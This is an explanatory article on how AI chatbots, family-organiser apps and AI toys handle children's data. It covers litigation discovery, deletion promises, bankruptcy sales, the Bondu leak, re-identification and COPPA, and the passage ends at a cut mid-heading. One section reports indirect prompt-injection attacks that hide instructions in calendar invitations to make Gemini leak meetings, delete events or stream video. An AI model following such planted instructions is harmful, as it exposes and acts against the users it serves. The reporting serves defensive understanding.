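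In October 2025 the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample of 20 million chats OpenAI should hand over. The news organisations wanted all of it, while OpenAI wanted to search it for the plaintiffs' text and produce only the matches. The plaintiffs had earlier estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats were relevant in that sense, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample.

Their argument for this relies on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new product harms the market for the original. ChatGPT could replace a newspaper without copying any of its sentences, by answering the questions that people used to take to the news. Chats with no copied text are therefore evidence about market harm, and they could help either side. OpenAI proposed to sort those chats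 into categories and share the results instead of the text, but the plaintiffs would then have had to rely on OpenAI's categories.

In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, Wang required OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why it would be inadequate to rely on its own removal of identifying details and on the protective order, which limits what the lawyers may do with the evidence. OpenAI appealed to Stein, calling this "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by such a court. It also pointed out that Wang had declined to make the Times hand over its staff's chat logs, which hold the same kinds of confidential material. That seems a fair complaint, though the Times had claimed a reporter's legal privilege over those logs, and Maya's mother has no comparable privilege.

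Stein ruled against OpenAI on 5 January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". This test is lenient, so he could uphold the rulings even if he would have chosen a different solution. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* adds that OpenAI had cited no case requiring Wang to choose the option least burdensome to users' privacy.

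Stein accepted that users had a real privacy interest but thought three things protected it: the protective order, the removal of identifying details, and the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million. The smaller sample makes it less likely that a given family's chats are included, but it doesn't protect a family whose chats are. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, and the National Law Review reports that Stein considered that case different because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications".

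That is true of Maya's mother, but not of Maya, the coach or the party guests, who submitted nothing and may not know that the chat exists. Under this reasoning, a conversation belongs to the person who typed it, but children's details mostly appear in conversations that someone else typed.

OpenAI has since complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. For the Times, only its outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hire may view the data, which the court also gave to the authors' side. A Times spokesperson told Fox News, in *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, that no user's privacy was at risk.

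### What removing names leaves behind

OpenAI told its users that it would remove identifying information, passwords and "other sensitive information" from the chats. It described a narrower process to the court, one that removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers. OpenAI said in its brief that the process is not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone.

Suppose the mother's 2024 chat said that Maya Brennan turns seven on 14 March, has speech therapy on Thursdays and trains with a football club on Tuesdays at four, and that the invitation should include the mother's phone number. If the process works, it removes Maya's full name and the phone number. A lawyer reading the result would still learn that a girl about to turn seven has speech therapy on Thursdays and football on Tuesdays. It is unclear whether her birthday would count as a numeric identifier.

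This is enough protection against nearly every reader, since a consultant looking for newspaper articles doesn't know who the girl is and has no reason to find out. It fails against a reader who already knows something about the family. Another parent at the club could recognise Maya from the timetable alone, and would then learn about the therapy. Dates of birth are especially revealing when combined with other details. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that a ZIP code, sex and full date of birth could single out 87% of people in the United States. A party chat could easily include all three if the venue's address was not removed.

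The protective order therefore matters as much as the scrubbing, because it keeps the chats away from people who might recognise someone in them. That protection depends on every lawyer and consultant following the order and keeping the data secure.

### What a deletion period can promise

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these as anonymous conversations that had only recently come to light. So a company may hold a very large number of old chats for years before they come up in a case.

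Other AI companies face similar demands. In August 2025 a California court ordered Anthropic to give a sample of five million records to music publishers that were suing it, although OpenAI says Anthropic had offered to do so. In January 2026 lawyers for the news organisations also asked for logs from Microsoft's Copilot, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* on the news aggregator Ground News. The May 2025 order was unusual because it imposed a general duty to keep chats that users had deleted, which neither of these examples involved. But Wang's reasoning was not specific to ChatGPT, and a judge could apply it to Gemini, Claude or Meta AI if their chats became evidence.

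Companies also take a legal risk when they delete data. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs and for concealing, over two years, that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade users' privacy (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). Disputes like this may well lead cautious company lawyers to keep more data than they need.

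A company follows its stated deletion period only when nobody has a legal claim on the data. OpenAI's 30-day period was accurate for most of ChatGPT's history and will probably be accurate for most chats deleted this year. But it can't be a guarantee, because neither the company nor the parent can predict which lawsuits will come, and most legal holds get far less publicity than this one did.

Deleting chats still helps, especially when done early. The preservation order did not cover chats whose 30-day deletion period ended before May 2025, and the sample of 20 million could not include chats OpenAI had already erased. University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, says a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data to begin with. Parents can also type less detail, since a vague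 entry such as "M appointment" stays vague in a copy under legal hold.

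## Assistant apps built for running a household

Several companies now sell assistants made only for family administration, including Fambot, Ohai, Norton Family Assistant and Kaleida, which comes from TrendLife, the consumer business of the cybersecurity company Trend Micro. Ollie was another until it closed on 6 November 2026. These apps use the same kind of language model as ChatGPT, but they find details about a family by themselves, so parents can't easily limit what the apps collect by typing less. Some of the companies are young, and almost everything public about how the apps treat children's data comes from the companies themselves. It therefore shows what they promise, not what their systems do.

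### How they differ from a chatbot

Claude opens a calendar only when a question requires it. Fambot "monitors connected channels continuously" and sends parents a digest each evening, according to its *FAQ's*. Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026) describes a shift across household AI from assistants that wait for a request to ones that are always on.

*Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (The Straits Times, 2026; first published in The New York Times) opens with an Ollie user in Kansas City whose five-year-old couldn't borrow a library book because the family had missed a rotating schedule of due dates on a printed sheet from school. The example shows why these apps appeal to parents. A parent can ask a chatbot only about deadlines she already knows about, but an assistant that reads everything from the school could catch the ones she has missed, as long as someone photographs the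 printed sheets.

According to Fambot's *Trust and Safety*, the app first identifies which emails are about the family, which presumably requires software to scan every message. It may then send the full text of the family emails to an outside AI company, and it stores the resulting dates, tasks and event details along with the digest. If a child's speech therapist emails a progress report, the whole report may go to the AI company, although the digest needs only the time of the next appointment. A message from a divorce lawyer might also count as family-related.

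Norton lists connections to a dozen services, including WhatsApp, Telegram, and ParentSquare and ClassDojo, which schools use to message parents. Its advertising shows a sample day on one screen, including a girl's name, her school, her bus time, a boy's dentist and the park where soccer practice starts at 3:30.

These apps also sort information by person. Fambot offers a profile for each family member. Famble, an app for European families, lists names, birthdays, ages, roles and notes among the data it collects, including for children who don't use it. Ollie's developer planned for the app to remember the birthdays of a child's friends and pick out presents, which would have required details about other families' children.

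The other difference is that several adults see the same information. Ohai's *AI School Calendar Integration* says that parents, caretakers and grandparents can all view the shared calendar of what Ohai calls a Circle. Parents choose which events to add, so they could leave therapy out. But if Maya's grandmother drives her to football on Tuesdays and therapy on Thursdays, sharing everything is easiest, and the Saturday babysitter then sees the therapy appointments too. One customer quoted on that page uses Ohai's reminders for speech therapy. Someone also has to remember to remove a babysitter who stops working for the family.

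### One football session in Ohai

Ohai's *Privacy Notice* (2025), in effect since 1 December 2025, lists in unusual detail what the company passes to OpenAI. The table applies that list to Maya's Tuesday entry, with invented details in the right column.

| Data Ohai shares with OpenAI | Maya's football session |
|---|---|
| Event title and description | "Maya football", "bring shin pads" |
| Location, start and end | The club's address, 4 pm to 5 pm |
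| Attendees' email addresses | The coach's address |
| Internal ID of the related child | A code that stands for Maya |
| Internal IDs of the adults dropping off and picking up | Codes for her mother and grandmother |
| Contacts' first names, email addresses and phone numbers | Perhaps the therapist and other parents |

The codes should mean little to OpenAI by themselves, but the title gives Maya's name anyway. Ohai itself knows whom each code stands for.

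An ordinary Google Calendar entry has no field for which child an event concerns or who will collect her. A general chatbot might infer these details from a few weeks of entries, but Ohai records them directly. This lets the app warn the right adult about a scheduling clash, but it also gives the company a record of where a child will be, when, and with whom.

### What the companies promise

Ohai, Fambot and HeyCarlton, an assistant that only adults may use, make quite different promises about this information.

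Ohai names its AI provider, while Fambot refers only to "an AI model provider". Among smaller apps, Pip names Anthropic and Google in its *Privacy Policy*, and Famowl's *Privacy Policy* names OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. A parent who wants to know how long the provider keeps a school email needs the provider's name, because they have to read its terms as well as the app's.

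Fambot says its AI providers are not allowed to train on family data. Ohai's notice contains no such promise about OpenAI, but OpenAI's standard business terms rule out training by default, so the practical difference may be small. Ohai says it trains its own algorithms on the interactions it records, which can include chats, phone and video calls, and conversations with third parties a user asks it to contact. If the mother has Ohai book a party venue, Ohai could train on its exchange with the venue. When Ohai launched, it told Fortune (2024) that it had also trained its technology on calendars scraped from the web.

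Ohai's staff may read some of this data. In its notice, Ohai says employees it calls Human Assistants may review a subset of customers' emails to check accuracy and improve its models. It also says people won't read email content except for certain purposes, "and only when the data has been aggregated and anonymized". But staff probably couldn't check whether the software had read a school's email correctly after it had been anonymised and combined with others. A parent can't tell from the notice which passage describes what happens.

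Ohai bars the use of Google data and connected email for advertising, but this restriction doesn't cover what Maya's mother types or says to the app. Ohai may share other personal data with advertising partners to promote its own services. It can also earn a commission if she asks for birthday gift ideas and buys a present through its link, though it says it doesn't give retailers her personal data for this.

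The companies differ most in how they delete data when a family leaves. HeyCarlton (2026) says it permanently deletes all of a family's data within 30 days of cancellation, and that users can delete it sooner by typing "/nuke". Fambot says it removes data from its active systems when a user disconnects or asks for deletion, typically within a few days, but that backups take longer and it may keep some information for legal or security reasons.

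Ohai doesn't undertake to delete anything until it receives a written request. Even then it may keep information for "legitimate business purposes", or because its archiving systems routinely hold it. Many people who stop using an app just remove it from their phone. If Maya's mother does that, Ohai could still have the record of who collected Maya from football when Maya is a teenager. (Ohai promises European users that it won't keep identifiable data for longer than necessary.)

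### When the company is sold or fails

In September 2026, *San Diego AI startup Ollie secures $7.5 million in seed funding* (Ramesh, 2026) described Ollie as a text-message assistant with a "strict privacy model". The service shut down less than two months later, so a parent who signed up after reading about it in The Straits Times on 18 October would have had it for less than three weeks. *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company had promised not to sell user data or train AI models on it. Its chief executive, Bill Lennon, said it hadn't grown fast enough against better-funded rivals to raise more money.

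Ollie planned to text users instructions for exporting their data and to refund unused months. That is more considerate than many shutdowns, but Chen's report doesn't mention deletion, and exporting data doesn't remove the company's copy. Some users have a legal right to deletion, and US regulators can treat a broken privacy promise as deception, so Chen slightly overstates the problem in writing that what happens to the data depends entirely on what a closing company chooses to do. Still, a company with no staff left may not answer a deletion request.

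A company can also transfer the data in a merger or a sale of its assets. Ohai's notice allows this, including for data from connected Google accounts, though Ohai promises reasonable notice first. Fambot says that it doesn't sell personal information, but its *Trust and Safety* page doesn't address a sale of the whole business. Fambot's longer privacy policy may cover that separately, as such policies often do.

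Character.AI, a chatbot app popular with teenagers, shows what such a sale can involve. Its maker filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Chapter 11 lets a company reorganise or sell its assets under court supervision, and here the assets included users' private chats. *Character.AI's Bankruptcy Sale Covers 21 Million Accounts' Chats* (Pritchard, 2026) reported on 2 December that the company wanted to sell chats from 21 million US accounts for $10 million, or about 48 cents an account. More than 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors, according to *Character.AI Chat Auction* (Reyes, 2026). In late November, 42 state attorneys general were trying to stop the auction, and KBY Technologies' *Character.AI Auction of Private Chats* warned that the buyer could be free to use the data however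 it liked.

A household assistant's records could be worth something to a buyer for the same reason as Character.AI's, even though Character.AI isn't a family organiser. Parents have little say over what happens to those records once creditors are involved. Nothing suggests that Ollie sold anyone's data.

Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids transferring personal data to outsiders can't sell that data against the policy unless a court approves the sale, after appointing an ombudsman to consider customers' privacy. This safeguard probably doesn't apply if the policy already allows a transfer in a business sale, as Ohai's does.

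Congress added this rule in 2005, after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried in 2000 to sell a customer list that included children's names and birth dates, despite promising never to share it. The US Federal Trade Commission sued, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 for Toysmart to destroy the list. The rule defines protected data mainly as what customers give about themselves, so it is less clear how far it covers what a parent gives about a child.

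### Apps that let the child in

HeyCarlton doesn't let children have accounts or talk to the assistant, and Ohai bars anyone under 13. Kaleida does let children use its assistant. *TrendLife launches Kaleida AI companion for families* (Tarre, 2026) describes a subscription that starts at AU$16.50 a month for up to four people, each with a separate AI profile. The profiles can share some household information, such as calendars and plans. A mode for children encourages them to think a question through instead of giving them the answer. Parents get a weekly report on how their children use AI, but not on what they say to it, which gives children some privacy from their parents.

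TrendLife says Kaleida can't perform calendar actions for children aged 8 to 12. Maya, who is nine, could ask it about dinosaurs but couldn't have it add a sleepover to the calendar. TrendLife doesn't say whether reading a calendar counts as an action.

Letting Maya use the assistant changes the legal position in the US, even with the calendar restriction. COPPA generally doesn't cover what her mother types into Ohai, but it can cover what Maya tells Kaleida, such as that she hates speech therapy. A company that offers a profile for an eight-year-old can hardly claim it didn't know a child was using it. If TrendLife offers Kaleida to US children, it would therefore need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the children's data.

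This gives companies an incentive to bar children from using their apps, because they can then avoid most of COPPA's duties while still building detailed profiles of children. Ohai promises to delete any data it finds it has collected "from anyone under the age of 13". That promise doesn't cover Maya's football session, her pickup arrangements or her date of birth, because her mother supplied them. In Europe, it matters less who entered the data. Famowl, for example, asks for a parent's consent under the GDPR before it creates a child's profile.

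This does not make an adults-only app worse for Maya, because Kaleida may collect her questions and worries as well as her timetable. COPPA's protections exist because of that extra collection.

TrendLife also says that it detects and masks identifying details before a request reaches an AI model. If this works, the model's provider might learn that some child has speech therapy on Thursdays, but not that the child is Maya. TrendLife would still have the original request. Its Google Calendar connection was in beta when it wrote its setup guide. The guide tells users to expect a warning that Google hasn't verified the app, and to click "Go to TrendLife (unsafe)". There may be no danger in this case, but the instruction is awkward coming from a company that sells protection against scams.

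### Asking Google about a child's screen time

On 1 December 2026 Google announced an assistant that answers parents' questions about data their children generate. *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) introduced it as part of Family Link, the app parents use to supervise a child's Google account and devices. It uses Gemini, and Google is releasing it first in the US, in English. According to *Family Link Gets Gemini for Easier Controls* (Tim, 2026), a parent can ask which app a child uses most, lock a phone for dinner or grant another half hour. The assistant also gives advice based on the child's device status, screen-time data and information from the web.

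If Maya has a tablet, her mother could ask the assistant why bedtime keeps slipping and learn that Maya plays a dinosaur game until nine. Maya generated this information by playing, whereas her mother typed in the football session, yet only her mother is talking to the assistant. Google tells parents that it may need their permission to collect, use or disclose information about a child under 13 with this kind of account.

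Google says it doesn't use children's screen-time data or parental control settings to train generative AI models, and it lets parents view and delete their chat history. But KBY Technologies' *Ask Family Link* notes, citing the technology site 9to5Google, that it is unclear whether the promise covers parents' conversations with the assistant. The promises about calendars had the same gap. Google's promise covers the record of Maya's two hours on the game. Google hasn't said whether it also covers a reply that repeats that record, or her mother's question about whether the game is making Maya's speech worse.

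### Whether a specialist app is the safer choice

The best argument for a specialist app is its narrow purpose. Fambot says it uses families' information only to help them organise family life. That doesn't obviously require the mother's work questions or worries about her marriage, which a general chatbot may store alongside Maya's timetable. HeyCarlton's automatic deletion after cancellation, if it works as described, is also better than anything the big chatbots offer by default. Separate profiles could keep a child's details out of unrelated chats.

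Subscription income is a weaker argument. Norton tells parents, "If it's free, you pay with your data", and says that it never shares or sells chats or uses them to train AI. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason to use data for advertising, but Ohai sells subscriptions while also working with advertising partners and earning commissions. Ollie charged subscribers too, but still closed. Lennon named Muse, apparently Meta's assistant, as one of the competitors that made it hard to grow. If so, a promise of privacy didn't win enough customers to beat an advertising company.

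In TrendLife's survey of 6,695 people in six countries, 56% of parents named the privacy and security of personal information as their main concern about AI at home, while 24% mentioned a lack of family features or guardrails. However, TrendLife had a product to sell, and parents who worry about privacy may not be willing to pay for it.

The case against specialist apps is that they hold more about Maya, though less about the mother. School messages, health appointments, pickups and the names of her friends' parents can all sit in one household account, visible to several adults. A start-up may protect that account as carefully as Google would, but a parent has no good way to check. Ollie advertised SOC 2 compliance, which refers to an audit of a company's security controls. The audit does not cover whether the company will still exist next year. When a large company closes a product, parents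 can still ask the company about their data.

A general chatbot with training turned off is probably enough for a single football club and a few school letters, and it exposes less data. A specialist app makes more sense for a family with several children, two homes and a lot of school email, especially if the company deletes everything automatically when the family cancels. Ohai users can send a photo of a schedule or forward a single email instead of connecting a whole mailbox, so Maya's mother could share the football timetable without the therapist's reports.

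If the company announces that it is closing the app, a parent should export the data they need and then send a written deletion request while the company still has staff to process it.

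## Leaked records, hostile calendar invitations and what strangers can do with the data

A company can keep its promises about training and advertising and still leave a child's records where strangers can read them, as security researchers showed with an AI toy. A stranger may also be able to get the records through the assistant itself, by hiding instructions in something it reads. Researchers have demonstrated this technique on Google's Gemini.

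### The Bondu exposure

Bondu sells a stuffed toy that uses AI to hold conversations with children. The security researcher Joseph Thacker (2026), in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, recounts that a neighbour had ordered two of them and asked him whether they were safe. On 10 January 2026 his friend Joel Margolis, another researcher, came across a Bondu web page with a "Login with Google" button. It was the company's administration console, and it let in anyone with a Google account. (Thacker's timeline gives the year as 2025, apparently by mistake, since the toy used GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August.)

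The table lists what the two men could see. Thacker confirms that parents set the goals, but the other entries in the right column are guesses based on how such toys work.

| What the console showed | Who probably supplied it |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of every conversation with the toy | The child |
| The child's name and birth date, and relatives' names | A parent, when setting up the toy |
| Likes and dislikes | A parent or the child |
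| Goals for the child | A parent |
| Rough location from the internet address, battery level, whether the toy was awake | The toy |

They could also have restarted the toys or changed their software. A second fault let them retrieve any child's profile by guessing its ID number. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, reports more than 50,000 exposed chat logs. This figure counts chats, so the number of children is presumably much smaller.

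Bondu reacted quickly once the report reached the right person. Margolis emailed its support team at 4:43 pm, then contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn and sent him the details at 6:44. Bondu took the console offline ten minutes later. By the next day it had fixed both faults and found a few others. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that the company found no evidence of misuse beyond the researchers' own visit. According to Thacker, Bondu based this on its access logs. That is decent evidence, although the company did the check itself.

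Bondu's toy collected the conversations directly from children, so COPPA covers it much more clearly than it covers an app that only parents use. The fault was an ordinary mistake about who may log in, unrelated to AI or to who supplied the data, and any company that keeps a profile of each child could make the same one. *This Fisher-Price Smart Toy Bear Had Data-Leak Vulnerability* (Hackett, 2016) described a similar case ten years earlier. According to Trend Micro's *Researchers Discover a Not-So-Smart Flaw In Smart Toy Bear*, that flaw exposed children's names, birth dates and genders. Fisher-Price fixed it and said nobody had stolen any account information.

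Bondu deleted audio recordings after a set period but apparently kept every transcript, so the console could show everything a child had ever said to the toy. The lesson that carries over best to household assistants is that deleted records can't leak, which is a good reason to prefer an app that deletes a family's data automatically to one that waits for a written request.

Everyone at Bondu helped with customer support, so the whole team could open the children's data. Thacker points out that criminals often trick or bribe support staff. A start-up that organises family calendars may well give its whole team the same kind of access.

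Parents had little chance of spotting any of this. Thacker's first impression was good, because the toy was expensive and Bondu's website had a safety page and mentioned two certifications. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) points out that Bondu didn't mention security or privacy in what it wrote about safety. Still, one start-up's mistake is weak evidence of how likely Google or OpenAI is to leave a similar page open.

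### Calendar invitations with hidden instructions

A connector puts event text into the model's prompt, so anyone who sends an invitation can write part of what the model reads. The model cannot always tell the user's instructions from instructions someone else has hidden in the data. Researchers call an attack that exploits this "indirect prompt injection".

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated 14 such attacks on Gemini's website, its mobile app and Google Assistant. The instructions arrived in calendar invitations, emails or shared documents, and took effect when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up. Some attacks made Gemini show the user false or abusive content, or delete calendar events. Others made it leak emails and meeting details, reveal the user's location, or stream video of the user over Zoom. It also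 opened the windows of one researcher's flat and switched on the boiler. The most obvious risk for Maya's family is the theft of calendar details, but a deleted entry could also leave a nine-year-old waiting outside a football club.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. That is a share of attack types, not of users in danger. Their scale, adapted from a security standard for cars, combines the worst likely damage (to money, daily life, safety or privacy) with an average of six scores for how easy the attack is, including the equipment, skill and time it takes. Reasonable people could score some of these differently. On the privacy part of the scale, stealing a user's calendar events counts as "severe", while working out which town or neighbourhood the user is in counts as only "moderate". That ordering makes sense for an adult's meetings, but a child's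 calendar also reveals her location.

Nassi and colleagues attacked only their own accounts and told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google responded by requiring users to confirm more of Gemini's sensitive actions, treating links more strictly, and using separate software to look for hidden instructions. When the researchers scored the threats again with defences in place, the risk fell to between very low and medium. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical". That is fair only in the sense that the study included no real victims, since the researchers had filmed the attacks working on Google's live products.

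The fixes did not end the problem. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes a January 2026 finding by the security firm Miggo that an invitation could make Gemini summarise a user's private meetings and put the summary where the sender could read it, while the user saw a harmless reply. The hidden text resembled an ordinary user request, so filters that look for suspicious wording were a poor defence. Google confirmed this weakness and fixed it too. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that a similar trick worked through notifications on Android phones. SecurityWeek has also covered research attacks on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

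Google no longer suggests that a permanent fix for indirect prompt injection is close. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for the company's AI security team that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google now collects new attacks from its own testers and outside researchers, generates variants and retrains its defences on the results. Gavish says this has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but gives no figure.

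Criminals don't seem to have made much use of the technique so far. Google researchers who scanned the web saw malicious attempts rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but SecurityWeek reports that none were particularly sophisticated. The figures don't cover calendars. TechSpot's *PSA* reported in October 2026 that ordinary phishing by calendar invitation had surged, mainly against work calendars. This kind of phishing is meant to fool the person who reads the invitation, so it works without an AI assistant. If Maya's mother receives a hostile invitation this year, it will most likely be of this kind.

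Someone targeting her assistant would need her email address and a reason to want her family's calendar, and few strangers have both. She can reduce the risk further by setting Google Calendar to add invitations only from people she knows, and by reading each confirmation request before she approves it. The calendar setting doesn't stop attacks that arrive through emails, shared documents or invitations from people she knows.

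### How few details single out one child

A stranger might get hold of a record without a name, either from a leak or from chats that a company has tried to anonymise. The record might contain a girl's date of birth, such as 14 March 2017, and the town where she lives.

If the town has 500 births a year, about 1.4 children are born there on an average day (500 divided by 365), so Maya can expect to share her full date of birth with about 1.4 other local children. Knowing the date narrows the 500 children down to two or three, but usually not to one.

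*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) gives a formula for the number of people in a group who share their birthday with nobody else. The formula implies that, among *n* children born in the same year, the chance that no other child has Maya's birthday is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹, because each of the other *n* − 1 children has a different birthday from hers with probability 364/365.

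| What the stranger knows besides the date of birth | Children born that year who fit | Chance that only Maya matches |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 500 | 25% |
| Town and sex | 250 | about 50% |
| School | 60 | 85% |
| School and sex | 30 | 92% |
| Football club | 15 | 96% |

These calculations assume that births are spread evenly over the year and ignore twins, but neither simplification changes the results much. The name of a school or club does the most to narrow down which child a record describes, and it is the kind of detail people add to a family calendar without thinking.

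*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used the 1990 census to estimate that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth uniquely identify 87% of the US population. With the town instead of the ZIP code, the figure was 53%, and with the county 18%. Golle got only 63% for ZIP codes with the 2000 census. He also got 61% for 1990, and could not explain why Sweeney's result was so much higher. The lower figure is probably the better one. A comment under a blog post by the mathematician John D. Cook gives a simple calculation that yields about 64%, assuming 25,000 people in each ZIP code. Golle also found that the share hardly changes between birth and the age of 50, so children are about as exposed as their parents. A full British postcode typically covers only a few dozen people, so combining it with sex and date of birth would identify a far larger share of people.

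Even when only one child matches a leaked record, a stranger still needs a list that connects birth dates to names. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes a test in which Sweeney used voter rolls and other public records to try to name 579 volunteers in a DNA project who had given their ZIP code, date of birth and gender. She named 241 of them, or 42%, and nearly all the names were right. This method works less well on children because they aren't on voter rolls. But another parent at the school already knows whose birthday is in March, and an assistant's records usually contain the child's first name.

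The easiest protection is to leave out the exact day of birth. In Golle's figures, 63% of people have a unique combination of sex, ZIP code and full date of birth. That share falls to 4.2% with only the month and year of birth, and to 0.2% with only the year.

### How strong the evidence is for each harm

No publicly known case of fraud, impersonation, stalking or custody trouble seems to have started with a child's details in an AI assistant. This is weak reassurance, because the products are new and victims rarely find out where somebody got their information. The documented cases involve data from other sources, and the evidence is much stronger for some harms than for others.

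**Identity fraud** is the best-documented harm. A criminal opens a credit card or another account in a child's name, and the family may not notice for years because children don't apply for loans. The best-known US figures come from Javelin Strategy & Research, a market research firm. Its *1.7 Million U.S. Children Fell Victim to Data Breaches* (2022) estimated that 915,000 children were victims of identity fraud in a year, at an average cost to the household of $1,128, plus 16 hours of work. AARP's *Criminals Target Children for Identity Theft and Fraud* puts this at one child in 80. Javelin's estimate for the previous year was more than 1.25 million (Javelin Strategy & Research, 2021).

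Javelin got the 2022 figure from an online survey of 5,000 households that had a dependent child at the time or in the previous six years. At a rate of one child in 80, the sample probably included only about a hundred victims, so a large change from one year to the next may mean little. The survey also missed any fraud that parents had not discovered. The sponsors also matter. In 2021 they included two identity-protection brands, one owned by the credit bureau Equifax, and in 2022 they were AARP and a children's online safety charity.

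Escalent's *2024 Child & Family Cybersecurity Study* (2024) was sponsored by another credit bureau, TransUnion, and the non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center. It states that one child in 19 has been a victim of identity fraud, apparently over six years, and recommends that banks offer identity protection for whole families. Its survey about children dates from July 2022, so the study adds less new evidence than its title suggests. It also gives one in eight as the proportion of children caught up in data breaches in one place and as the proportion who are victims of identity theft in another, although the two are very different.

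Even if the totals are roughly right, they are weak evidence about assistants. In 67% of affected households in the 2022 survey, the family knew the perpetrator, most often a step-parent or a parent's partner. Someone like that doesn't need a leak to learn Maya's birthday. In the 2024 report, criminals most often misused mobile numbers and logins. To open an account in Maya's name in the US, a stranger would usually also need her Social Security number, which is more likely to be in a connected mailbox than in a calendar.

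**Impersonation scams** also happen, but there is less evidence about how much a child's timetable helps them. A text to Maya's mother that mentions Maya, the club and Tuesday at four, and asks for a payment to the coach, would be more convincing than a generic request. Escalent warns that criminals use what children post about their pets, siblings and sports to win the children's trust, but doesn't count such cases. In 2023 an Arizona mother, Jennifer DeStefano, told a US Senate subcommittee about a call in which she heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, before a man demanded a ransom. Her daughter was safe on a ski trip. It is unclear where the caller got the voice.

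Most of the evidence that a stranger could locate a child comes from faults that researchers found before anyone is known to have used them. Hackett reported flaws in the Fisher-Price bear and the hereO watch, which shows parents where family members are. Bondu's console gave only a rough location. A calendar, by contrast, shows where a child will be next week, and Ohai's records can include who collects her.

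The harm would be terrible but is very rare. A study for the US Justice Department estimated that in 2011, 105 children were victims of the kind of kidnapping parents fear most, by a stranger or slight acquaintance. An earlier study for the department estimated about 204,000 abductions by family members in 1999, though its broad definition included a parent keeping a child longer than a custody agreement allowed. A leaked timetable therefore matters most to a family hiding from someone, such as a violent former partner, who may need only the name of a school to find them.

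In **custody disputes**, a parent's chats with an assistant could become evidence without any hacking. Family courts have long accepted texts and social media posts as evidence. In a 2010 survey by the American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers, 81% of members said they had seen more evidence from social networks over the previous five years. The survey covered divorce in general, and lawyers who had seen such evidence may have been more likely to respond. If Maya's parents separated, her father's lawyer might ask for the chats in which her mother said that she was exhausted or had forgotten speech therapy again.

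Some such uses are legitimate. A judge deciding where Maya should live has good reason to ask who takes her to therapy, and a calendar may be a more reliable record of that than either parent's account. Secret access is more clearly misuse, as when a former partner still knows the password, remains in the shared household account or can open a calendar that nobody unshared. That person also has the mother's email address and possibly a motive, while most strangers have neither. After a separation, checking who can still see the family calendar, the mailbox and the assistant's account will probably protect a child more than any setting for model training.

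## COPPA: a US law about data collected from children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the main US federal law on children's data online. Congress passed it in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes and enforces the detailed regulations, known as the COPPA Rule. The limit described earlier, that COPPA generally doesn't cover what a parent types or connects, comes from the wording of the statute itself.

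### Which companies COPPA binds

COPPA applies to "operators", meaning anyone who runs a commercial website or online service and collects personal information through it. The Federal Trade Commission's staff guide, *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, counts mobile apps, connected toys and voice assistants as online services, so an AI assistant can be one. Most nonprofits are exempt, but the law covers foreign companies that aim a service at children in the United States or knowingly collect data from them.

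An operator has duties under COPPA if it directs its service, or part of it, to children under 13. The operator of a general-audience service has these duties only once it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child.

The FTC decides whether a service is directed to children by looking at factors such as its subject matter, cartoon characters, music and advertising. Since 2025 the Rule has also listed marketing plans, user reviews and the ages of people who use similar services. Bondu's talking toy is clearly directed to children. Ohai probably isn't, because its customers are parents, and a service isn't child-directed merely because its material is suitable for children. A ban on children in the terms of service doesn't determine whether a service is child-directed.

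Kaleida is harder to classify because it serves whole families but has a mode for children. If part of a service is directed to children, the company must treat every user of that part as a child. It can avoid this only if children are not the main audience and it checks ages before it collects anything.

### When a birthday or a hobby counts

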